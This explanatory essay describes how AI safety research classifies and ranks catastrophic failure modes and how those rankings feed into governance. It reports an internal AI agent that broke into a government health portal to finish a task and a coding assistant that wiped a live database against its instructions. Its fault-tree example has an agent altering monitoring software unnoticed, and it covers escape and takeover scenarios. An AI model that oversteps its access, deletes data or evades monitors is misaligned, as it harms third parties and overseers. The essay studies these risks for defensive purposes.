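# How technical AI safety research ranks failure modes by catastrophic risk, and how the rankings inform governance

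## Background: from a technical finding to a policy priority

Technical AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems can fail, how people can misuse them, and how to prevent both. AI governance is the use of laws, standards and company rules to decide who may build and deploy such systems and on what conditions. Safety researchers have now given policymakers more findings than anyone can act on. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that one catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

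The offices that would have to act are small. The European Union's AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2026. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that before enforcement began the Office had a little over 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Office was adding another 38 people as enforcement started. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. If the safety unit divided the MIT catalogue among its staff, each person would have about forty risks to cover, in addition to requesting documents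 from companies and testing their models. Safety teams inside the companies face a similar shortage, since every evaluation they run takes researchers and computing time away from another.

Organisations are usually advised to manage risks by ranking them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rank AI risks, citing guidance from two standards bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) advises them to rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size and summed over the outcomes, and then to spend effort in proportion. This advice is harder to follow in AI safety because people often disagree about what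 the items on the list are.

### The parts of a risk

A household water heater illustrates the vocabulary. Its tank holds hot water under pressure, which is a hazard, a potential source of harm, even if nothing ever goes wrong. A thermostat limits the temperature, and a relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. A valve that stays shut when it should open is an example of a failure mode, a distinct way in which a system, its use or its oversight can go wrong. Possible causes include limescale jamming the valve or a plumber capping its outlet. If the thermostat works, a jammed valve can go unnoticed for years and hurt nobody. If the thermostat sticks as well, the water overheats, the pressure passes the limit and the tank bursts. The whole sequence, from hot water under pressure to a burst tank in an occupied room, is a risk scenario. The harm is the resulting injury and damage.

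*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of risk in an ISO safety guide, which combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Touzet and colleagues find the same idea in a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who described risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The risk from the heater is then a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), in which *s* is one scenario, *p* its probability over some period and *x* the size of the harm. The burst tank has a small *p* and a large *x*, whereas a scald from an overheated tap is more likely and less harmful. Touzet and colleagues want scenarios and numbers developed together, because numbers alone miss whole routes to harm and people need numbers to choose between scenarios.

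A ranking should keep cause, failure mode and consequence separate. "Limescale", "valve stuck shut" and "burst tank" can all describe the same explosion, and anyone who lists all three and adds up their probabilities will count it three times. They also call for different safeguards. Descaling removes one cause, a second valve guards against the failure mode whatever caused it, and a concrete wall around the tank limits the consequence without addressing the other two.

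An AI case from June 2026 has the same parts, though they are harder to identify. An internal OpenAI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) was assigned to research medical spending. It was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

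The hazard was a model that could find and exploit flaws in a web server, together with a route to the internet. The failure mode was that the agent pursued a legitimate task by unauthorised means. A flaw in the portal and the absence of the usual safeguards contributed to the failure, but they do not explain why the agent exploited the flaw once it had found it. Possible explanations include training that rewarded finished tasks, loose instructions, and a failure to recognise a boundary. Each would need a different fix.

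The damage was limited. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no deleted data and no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, though the prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable". The damage could have been far worse if the same failure mode had occurred in an agent with access to the controls of a hospital or a power grid. A criminal who deliberately used a model to attack the same portal could have taken the same files, but that would be misuse. The size of the damage is therefore a poor guide to which failure mode occurred or how bad the next instance will be.

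The same incident involved a second failure mode, in oversight. The break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the message the following afternoon. An agent's break-in and a company's slowness to detect it have separate causes. If the agent did lasting damage within hours, the slow detection might matter more than the break-in.

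Writers on AI do not use these words consistently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes the field for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Its own example of a hazard is a language model that produces biased text, which an engineer would more likely call a failure mode. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier model is safe, uses the short definition from safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method for studying how controllers keep a process within bounds, defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under particular outside conditions. Its glossary also drops the word "accident" to leave room for deliberate misuse.

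For AI models, the most useful definition of "hazard" is the narrow one, a dangerous capability or tendency of the model. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability is a source of risk but not yet a risk, and this definition keeps the two separate. A high score on a test of hacking skill does not establish a risk until someone specifies who would use the skill, against which targets and defences, and with what result. When the scenario contains an adversary who means to cause harm, such as a criminal group, specialists call that account a threat model. Others also use the term for unintended harms, as long as the account names the source of the harm, the steps that lead to it and the defences against it.

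### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning. Saeri and colleagues define it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy, within five years. These thresholds are meant to be equivalent, but they probably aren't. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at around $10 million when they weigh the costs of a regulation. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote, suggesting that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Legislators have chosen other thresholds. A "10% chance of catastrophe" therefore means little unless the size of the harm and the period are specified.

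Some outcomes differ in kind, so size alone is not enough to classify them. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish recoverable disasters like this from three permanent outcomes. The first is human extinction, in which no member of the species remains alive. The second is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, even though people might be numerous, healthy and rich.

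The endpoints can overlap, and a death toll is not enough to tell them apart. Two catastrophes that kill the same number of people may leave very different futures if only one destroys the knowledge and organisation needed for rebuilding. Disempowerment need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to it, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another because the automated system does the job better. Each step may be reasonable. The loss of control becomes existential, meaning that it permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future potential, only if people also lose the means of reversing those steps.

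Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between disasters and permanent endpoints into a short identity. Let *C* be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *E* the event that any of the three endpoints comes about. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

They offer no estimates, so the figures here are invented. If the catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and one such catastrophe in twenty leads to a permanent endpoint, the first term is 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a probability of 1%, the total is 1.5%, and a tally of disasters would miss two thirds of it. Two careful researchers could therefore produce different lists if one ranked failure modes by expected deaths and the other by their contribution to P(*E*).

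Evidence that AI could bring down financial systems or start a regional war helps in estimating P(*C*), or the probability of something milder than *C*, but it helps little with P(*E* given *C*). People live in many places, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some would adapt. Anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and nobody would survive. Arguing for irreversible collapse requires explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

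### Who finds the risks and who acts on them

Technical safety researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how training produces unwanted behaviour, build safeguards and monitoring, and reconstruct incidents like the Medicare one. Some, such as Touzet and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, specialise in estimating risk.

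Policy comes from several places too. Legislatures write statutes, and regulators interpret and enforce them. Standards bodies such as ISO and NIST publish methods that companies and regulators adopt. Companies also make policy when they decide which tests a model must pass before release, so the same firm may discover a risk, estimate it and decide what to do about it.

In the EU, the AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports them, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Few of the officials and legislators who set budgets and legal duties will test a model themselves,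 so they depend on advice from researchers. A ranked list is one of the most compact forms that advice can take.

### The argument for letting rankings guide policy

The case for acting on such a list rests on five premises.

1. Researchers can tell failure modes apart. They can divide the ways things go wrong into a list whose entries name different things, so that two teams looking at one incident would file it in the same place.
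2. Researchers can compare how much each failure mode contributes to catastrophic risk. This takes a common measure, with a stated size of harm and a stated period, that applies to a hacking agent as well as to a slow loss of human influence.
3. The estimates are reliable enough to act on. They need not be exact. The errors have to be small enough, next to the gaps between entries, that better information would leave the top of the list roughly where it is.
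4. Policy effort should follow the ranking. Staff, money and legal duties should go first to the failure modes that contribute most.
5. Institutions transmit the ranking without distorting it. A finding may pass from a laboratory's test into a report, from the report into a standard or a statute, and from there to an inspector's checklist. The priorities at the end should match the ones at the start.

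If all five hold, policymakers have good reason to let technical rankings decide what they work on first.

These claims are of different kinds, and evidence for one may not support another. Distinguishing failure modes, comparing them and estimating them reliably are technical tasks that build on each other, since comparing two entries is not useful if both describe the same event. The claim that effort should follow the ranking is a judgement about what governments ought to do, and measuring a model cannot settle it. Touzet and colleagues want far more quantification than AI developers now provide, but they still leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers and public deliberation. Whether the ranking is passed on faithfully depends on how organisations behave, and someone could accept the rest of the argument and still expect a sound ranking to be in the wrong order by the time it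 becomes law.

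## Identifying failure modes and telling them apart

The earliest lists of AI failure modes came from researchers writing down the problems they thought worth working on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It described five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective didn't cover vases, or hide a mess from its own sensors because its reward depended on seeing no mess. The other three problems were supervising work that people can only spot-check, exploring without doing damage, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. Researchers could study each problem in a small experiment without estimating how many people a failure might hurt.

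*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the routes to catastrophe into malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational risks such as a weak safety culture, and rogue AIs that people cannot control. It describes these as intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes respectively. One event can easily have two of these causes. The paper puts model theft under organisational risks, but if the thief used the model to attack a power grid, that would also be malicious use. It puts the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents under malicious use, although the agents would then be rogue AIs. This overlap does little harm in a survey meant to suggest remedies, but it matters more once someone assigns a number to each category and compares them.

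### From 1,725 entries to 24

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines many such lists from published documents. To find these documents, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases, followed citations forward and backward, and asked the documents' authors to suggest more. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, with quotations and page numbers. The first version, in August 2024, listed about 770 risks from 43 documents, and three updates had taken the total past 1,700 by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

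To reduce the entries to a usable number, Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into the existing classification that fitted best. When a risk didn't fit, they added or changed a category and sorted again, until every risk had a place. The sources described both how risks arise, as in "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and specific things that can go wrong, as in "noisy training data". Neither kind of description fits inside the other, so the team ended up with two schemes. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain scheme has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and misuse, divided into 24 subdomains.

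Pooling the lists captured more risks than any single list did. In the version of the Repository that covered 65 frameworks, the average document addressed 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest addressed 19. But how often a risk appears is a poor guide to how much it matters. Competitive dynamics, the Repository's name for an AI race, made up about 1% of the entries, compared with 8% for toxic content, yet the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues later ranked the race among the five most severe risks.

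The 24 subdomains also mix hazards ("AI possessing dangerous capabilities"), failure modes ("lack of capability or robustness"), causes ("competitive dynamics") and harms ("increased inequality"). Another review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), draws on 86 papers and lists 13 categories of risk separately from 50 sources that contribute to them. This separation helps, but the 13 categories include both governance failures and loss of control, and the first could well cause the second.

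Two teams could classify the Medicare break-in differently. It could go under AI acting against its designers' goals, since nobody asked the agent to break in. It could also go under dangerous capabilities, which include hacking, or under lack of robustness, if the agent failed to recognise a boundary. The timing is also unclear, because the agent was doing real work inside the company but was not a public product. Slattery and colleagues assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, but careful coders could still disagree about which one that is.

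### Working backwards and forwards from a failure

Engineers usually build their lists by examining the system itself. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides the system into parts or functions and lists every way each one can fail. For each failure, they record the effects on neighbouring parts and the whole system, the possible causes, and how someone would notice it. Many teams then score the rows to decide which failures to fix first. For the relief valve on the water heater, the table would have one row for "stuck shut" and another for "stuck open", which floods the floor at once.

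A fault tree traces a harm back to its possible causes. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and asks what would be enough to cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until the answers are simple enough to need no further breakdown.

A company that lets an AI agent write and change its internal software makes a suitable example. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose the top event, *T*, is that a harmful change to the company's monitoring software stays in place until it causes serious damage. A simple tree needs five basic events:

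- *M*: the agent makes the change in pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend
- *E*: the agent makes the change by mistake
- *W*: the agent has permission to alter the monitoring software
- *D*: the remaining monitors miss the change
- *L*: the monitors catch it, but too late

Then

*T* = (*M* or *E*) and *W* and (*D* or *L*).

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: *MWD*, *MWL*, *EWD* and *EWL*. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. The University of Nottingham's *fault tree analysis presentation* defines a minimal cut set as a list of failed states that is both necessary and sufficient for the system to fail, so removing any state from a combination stops that combination from causing the failure. *W* is in all four, so withdrawing the permission blocks every combination. Training that eliminated *M* would still leave *EWD* and *EWL*.

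The tree doesn't determine which event to call the "failure mode". The people who train the agent would probably choose *M*. The people who run the monitors would choose *D*, and they could draw a separate tree with *D* at the top. Two analysts can also draw differently shaped trees for the same system, according to the presentation. Comparing their cut sets is therefore a better test of whether they agree than comparing their diagrams or box labels.

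An event tree runs the other way. It begins with a first failure and asks, in order, whether each safeguard works. Starting from the moment the agent writes a harmful change, there might be three questions:

| Does a reviewer reject it? | Does an alarm sound in time? | Can staff restore the system? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Near miss |
| No | Yes | Yes | Contained incident |
| No | Yes | No | Loss of control that staff can see but not reverse |
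| No | No | Yes | Damage, then recovery |
| No | No | No | Loss of control that staff discover late |

One failure has five possible outcomes here, from a near miss to something very serious. Anyone who ranks "agent writes harmful change" as a single item has to specify which outcomes it includes. The fault tree instead groups several failures under one outcome, so ranking by outcome would hide the differences between a mistaken agent and a misaligned one.

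Both trees also require identifiable steps that either happen or do not. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using them because the standard tree methods trace harm to the failure of particular parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also rejected FMEA because it catalogues how individual components fail and is less suited to dangers that come from interactions between components.

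### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Carlucci and colleagues instead used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for studying how controllers keep a process within bounds. A controller can be a person, a program or a committee. It issues commands, receives feedback, and has some model of the process it controls.

The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can command what and who gets which feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Last, they look for reasons a controller might act unsafely, such as an outdated picture of the process or feedback that arrives after the damage.

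One of the eight hazardous states that Carlucci and colleagues found for the coding agent is a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the model in use. This can happen while every part works as designed, if the company replaces the model with a better one and leaves the safeguards unchanged. An analyst drawing a fault tree could include "safeguards out of date" as a basic event, but only if they had already thought of it. STPA is more likely to reveal the problem, because the analyst has to ask what information about the model each controller relies on and how the controller would get corrected information if it were wrong.

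Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety arrangements. They noticed that code reviewers judge changes one at a time, so nobody may be checking the combined effect of a long series of acceptable changes. The published material also named someone with authority to widen a model's deployment, but nobody with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such a person without saying so, but an outsider compiling a list of failure modes has only the public record to work from.

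*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) turns the same approach into prompts for people who run AI systems. The prompts cover each part of the control loop, from the controller's decision rule to delays in its sensors. So far they apply to a simple loop in everyday operation. The paper does not fully work out cases with many interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, or no single controller, which are among the cases that most worry people who write about catastrophe.

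Carlucci and colleagues also say that different analysts applying STPA to the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They present their own results as one defensible application. Others can inspect such disagreements, though, because a second team can find the box or arrow where its diagram differs from the first team's.

### Routes to catastrophe and degrees of lost control

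Pathway models are less detailed than any of these analyses but cover more risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from hazard to event to consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The other five risks are cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

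There is a good case for listing the sudden and gradual loss-of-control chains separately, because they have little in common. In the sudden version, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, builds weapons and drones and causes human extinction. In the gradual version, AI systems with ordinary general abilities displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy without any single system seizing it. Chin puts most remedies for the sudden case early in the chain, including a halt to development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Early intervention is difficult in the gradual case because customers want general ability, so much of the work has to come later, in how society adapts to the technology.

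The same chains can also overlap. Chin's example of sudden loss of control involves bioweapons, so a death from an AI-designed pathogen belongs to one risk if a terrorist released it and to another if the AI did. The hazard and the first mover differ, although hospitals would face much the same emergency. Chin accepts that the classification is partly subjective, that each chain is only one example of how the harm might occur, and that none has a probability attached.

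Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, divided loss of control by severity. Official definitions were of little help to them. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act counts any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That might include an AI that cheats on a test, or a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. This excludes both cases, as well as the Medicare break-in, which was arguably a loss of control under the EU code.

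Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The degrees differ in severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and in persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts.

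To test the scheme, they read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost, and the estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion for extinction. They capped deviations at $1.4 billion, so none of the scenarios they plotted is a deviation. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of their chart show the same thing. This would make it hard to distinguish a short disaster that does enormous damage from a mild one that nobody can stop, which was the reason for having two measures.

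Stix and colleagues grouped the 12 loss-of-control scenarios by outcome, such as pandemic, war or extinction, rather than by failure mode. They did so because most of the scenarios they read had several cascading mechanisms that they found largely impossible to separate consistently.

### Entries that overlap

Some categories overlap in the list that experts have since ranked, such as the Repository's subdomains "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues assign a harm to weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that an AI that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

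Let *A* be a catastrophe that depends on a dangerous capability, and *B* a catastrophe in which someone uses AI as a weapon. The probability that at least one happens is

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

An AI has to be good at hacking or weapons design before it adds much to an attack, so most of *B* probably lies inside *A*. If all of it did, the sum would reduce to P(*A*), and the second entry would add nothing. Both entries could still rank near the top, and a reader would take them for two large problems. One fix is to treat the capability as a hazard and list only the scenarios that follow from it, separated by who starts the harmful act: a person who means harm, an AI acting without authority, or a person or machine making a mistake. This would leave some borderline cases, but far fewer.

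A race between developers is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues list it as one of four main sources of catastrophe, and the Repository gives it a subdomain, defined as competition that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Under that definition, a race causes harm by making other failures more likely, so adding separate estimates of the harm from racing and the harm from misaligned or unreliable systems would count many of the same disasters twice. Chin describes a different route, in which the race raises tension between states until an incident starts a war. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

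The AI race is probably best split into two parts. War caused by rivalry over AI is a scenario that can be listed alongside the others. Pressure to cut corners is a cause, so it belongs in the analysis of each failure it makes more likely. Policymakers may still want to address this pressure first because it contributes to so many failures, but that would be a judgement about where to intervene. "Governance failure", another of the 24 subdomains, needs similar treatment.

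The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form than the argument needs. Researchers can tell scenarios apart when they write out the steps and say who acts, what fails and where the account stops. They do much less well with the short labels on published lists, which are what experts and officials usually receive.

### Splitting and merging

The ranking of failure modes can depend on how finely they are divided, even when the categories don't overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse of AI has a 6 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over some period and loss of control has a 5 in 1,000 chance, so misuse ranks first. Splitting misuse into biological attacks (3 in 1,000), cyberattacks (2 in 1,000) and mass manipulation (1 in 1,000) moves loss of control to the top, although nobody has learned anything new about the risks. If an agency then assigns one team to each entry,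 misuse gets three teams and loss of control gets one.

Published lists divide the same risks differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat malicious use and rogue AI as single categories. The Repository divides misuse into three subdomains. Chin separates cyber offence from weapons of mass destruction, and lists two kinds of loss of control instead of a single rogue AI category. These choices alone can move a risk several places between lists.

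Environmental regulators have faced the same difficulty. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the problems it was responsible for, and more than thirty states and municipalities later ran similar exercises. *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) describes how the EPA drew its categories from existing laws and programmes, which made it easy to compare the results with its budget. But the resulting list mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and the people exposed to it, and the agency's own scientific advisers criticised the list for ignoring double counting.

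Vermont treated outdoor air pollution as one problem and ranked it fourth for its danger to health. Arizona split it into three entries, rating fine particles high, hazardous air pollutants medium and most other air pollutants low. The different categories do not fully explain the difference in rankings, because local conditions also differ and Vermont used a public committee where Arizona used experts. Arizona's overall rating for outdoor air pollution depends on how its three entries are combined. To compare projects, Konisky merged such entries in two ways. Taking the highest rating gives Arizona "high", and taking the average gives "medium".

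Splitting a category can also affect the estimates themselves. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 article) that when people judge how likely the branches of a fault tree are, dividing one branch into two makes it seem more important. Their participants also tended not to notice missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirms that when an experimenter removes branches, people do not move all of the lost probability to "all other causes". Its main explanation is that people give too little weight to causes that do not come to mind. People are likely to underestimate a failure mode missing from a list of AI failure modes for the same reason, and a catch-all entry would correct only part of the underestimate.

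*Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that defining risk categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the resulting ranking. Morgan and colleagues recommend trying several schemes and borrowing from each. Ideally, different groups would rank the same risks under different categories, but they doubt that agencies have the resources or patience for this and suggest that others in society might do it. AI researchers could get much of the benefit with less work by estimating the risk from individual scenarios, then totalling the estimates under two or three sets of categories. If a risk stayed near the top under every set, its position would be due to the estimates rather than the choice of categories.

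## What it means to contribute to catastrophic risk

A list of clearly separated scenarios still has no order until someone decides what to measure. Suppose a scenario has a probability *p* of happening in a given year and would kill *x* people. At least four measures could determine its rank:

- its probability, *p*
- its expected harm, *p* × *x*, summed over the possible outcomes if the death toll is uncertain
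- its tail probability, P(*X* > *t*), which is the chance that the harm *X* exceeds a stated large size *t*
- the risk that AI adds over the baseline, (*p* − *p*₀) × *x*, where *p*₀ is the probability the scenario would have without the AI capability in question

The last formula assumes that AI changes only how likely the scenario is. If AI also raises the death toll from *x*₀ to *x*, the added risk is *px* − *p*₀*x*₀.

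### Three scenarios in four orders

The three scenarios below are invented. A is a severe pandemic, which could easily happen without AI. B is a wave of attacks on hospitals and power stations, which AI makes much more likely. In C, an AI system escapes human control and kills a large part of humanity.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 20,000 | 1 billion |
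| Probability per year without AI | 0.8% | 5% | 0 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance per year of over 500,000 deaths | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths per year added by AI | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |

The scenarios rank B, A, C by probability and A, C, B by the chance of more than 500,000 deaths. They rank C, A, B by expected deaths, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion people outweighs everything else in the table. They rank C, B, A by the expected deaths that AI adds, because 8,000 of the pandemic's 10,000 expected deaths would occur without AI. Each scenario comes first under at least one measure and last under at least one other. Analysts who agree on every figure in the table could therefore give a minister different rankings, depending on the measure they use.

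Ranking by probability ignores the size of the harm, and the relative likelihood of two events depends on the period considered. In a single year, the attacks are 20 times as likely as the pandemic. Over ten years, if the years are independent, the chance of at least one wave of attacks is 89% and the chance of at least one pandemic is about 10%, so the ratio falls to about nine.

Expected harm accounts for size, but it is hard to apply to the largest outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a standard risk assessment appear infinite. Every such scenario would then outrank every ordinary disaster, and no two such scenarios could be compared with each other. Counting only people now alive avoids this problem. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance per year comes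 to 8,000 expected deaths per year, slightly fewer than the pandemic in the table. Including all the people who would never be born would make the figure far higher. Testing a model can't settle whether to include them, because that is an ethical question.

Tail probability depends heavily on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues count a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, which excludes the pandemic, with exactly a million, and leaves only C. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, an essay on routes to AI disaster, sets its threshold at the death of about 90% of the world's population, which would exclude C too. The measure also treats all outcomes above the threshold alike, so at a threshold of 500,000, a death in C counts for a thousandth as much as a death in A.

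Risk added over the baseline is difficult to measure because the baseline must be chosen. It could be a world without any advanced AI, or the present world without one particular model. Suppose two companies have each published a model that could guide a terrorist through an attack, and the terrorist would use whichever was available. Each company could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, because withdrawing that model alone would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so *p*₀ is always an estimate.

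### When a catastrophe needs two failures

Failure modes are harder to compare than whole scenarios because they often cause harm only in combination. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a failure of the oversight that should have caught it. If each has a 10% chance of occurring, independent of the other, the risk of catastrophe is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

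Training that always produced aligned models would remove the whole 1% risk, and so would perfect oversight. If a failure's contribution is the risk that would disappear without it, the training failure and the oversight failure each contribute 100% of the risk, for a total of 200%. A government that funded programmes to fix both and added up their benefits would expect to remove twice as much risk as there is. For the two published models, contributions defined this way sum to zero.

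Reliability engineers use several "importance measures" to decide which parts of a machine matter most. *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand, describes the main ones. Below, *Q* is the probability of the catastrophe and *q* is the probability of one of the failures that lead to it.

Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which *Q* changes as *q* changes, with everything else held constant:

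*I*ᴮ = ∂*Q*/∂*q* = *Q*(failure certain) − *Q*(failure impossible).

In the example, Birnbaum's measure is 0.1 for both failures, so lowering the chance of misalignment by one percentage point lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure for one failure depends only on the other failures and on how they combine. If 30% of models were misaligned and oversight failed 2% of the time, the measure would be 0.3 for oversight and 0.02 for misalignment. Rausand notes that when a system fails only if all its components fail, the measure is highest for the most reliable component. Here that is oversight, because a reduction of one percentage point would remove half of its failures but only a thirtieth of the misaligned models.

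Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the catastrophe. A failure's Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has occurred, given that the catastrophe has. Here the only cut set is "misaligned model and failed oversight", so both failures score 100%. Scores can sum to more than 100% because the measure counts a joint disaster once for every failure involved.

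Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk that would remain if the failure could never happen:

RRW = *Q* / *Q*(failure impossible).

If preventing either failure prevents the catastrophe, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Another measure, risk achievement worth, is the risk if the failure were certain, divided by the current risk. If oversight were certain to fail, the risk would rise from 1% to 10%, a ratio of 10. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined both measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They intended the first measure for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for choosing which existing safety features most need to stay reliable.

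None of these measures divides the 1% into shares that add up to 1%. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does. Imagine starting with no possible failures and introducing them one at a time, noting how much risk each one adds when it arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. If *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the failures in the set *S* can occur, the share of failure *i* among *n* failures is

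φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(those before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)].

Two failures can be added in two orders. In either order, the first adds no risk because it is harmless alone, and the second adds 1%. Averaged over both orders, each failure contributes 0.5%.

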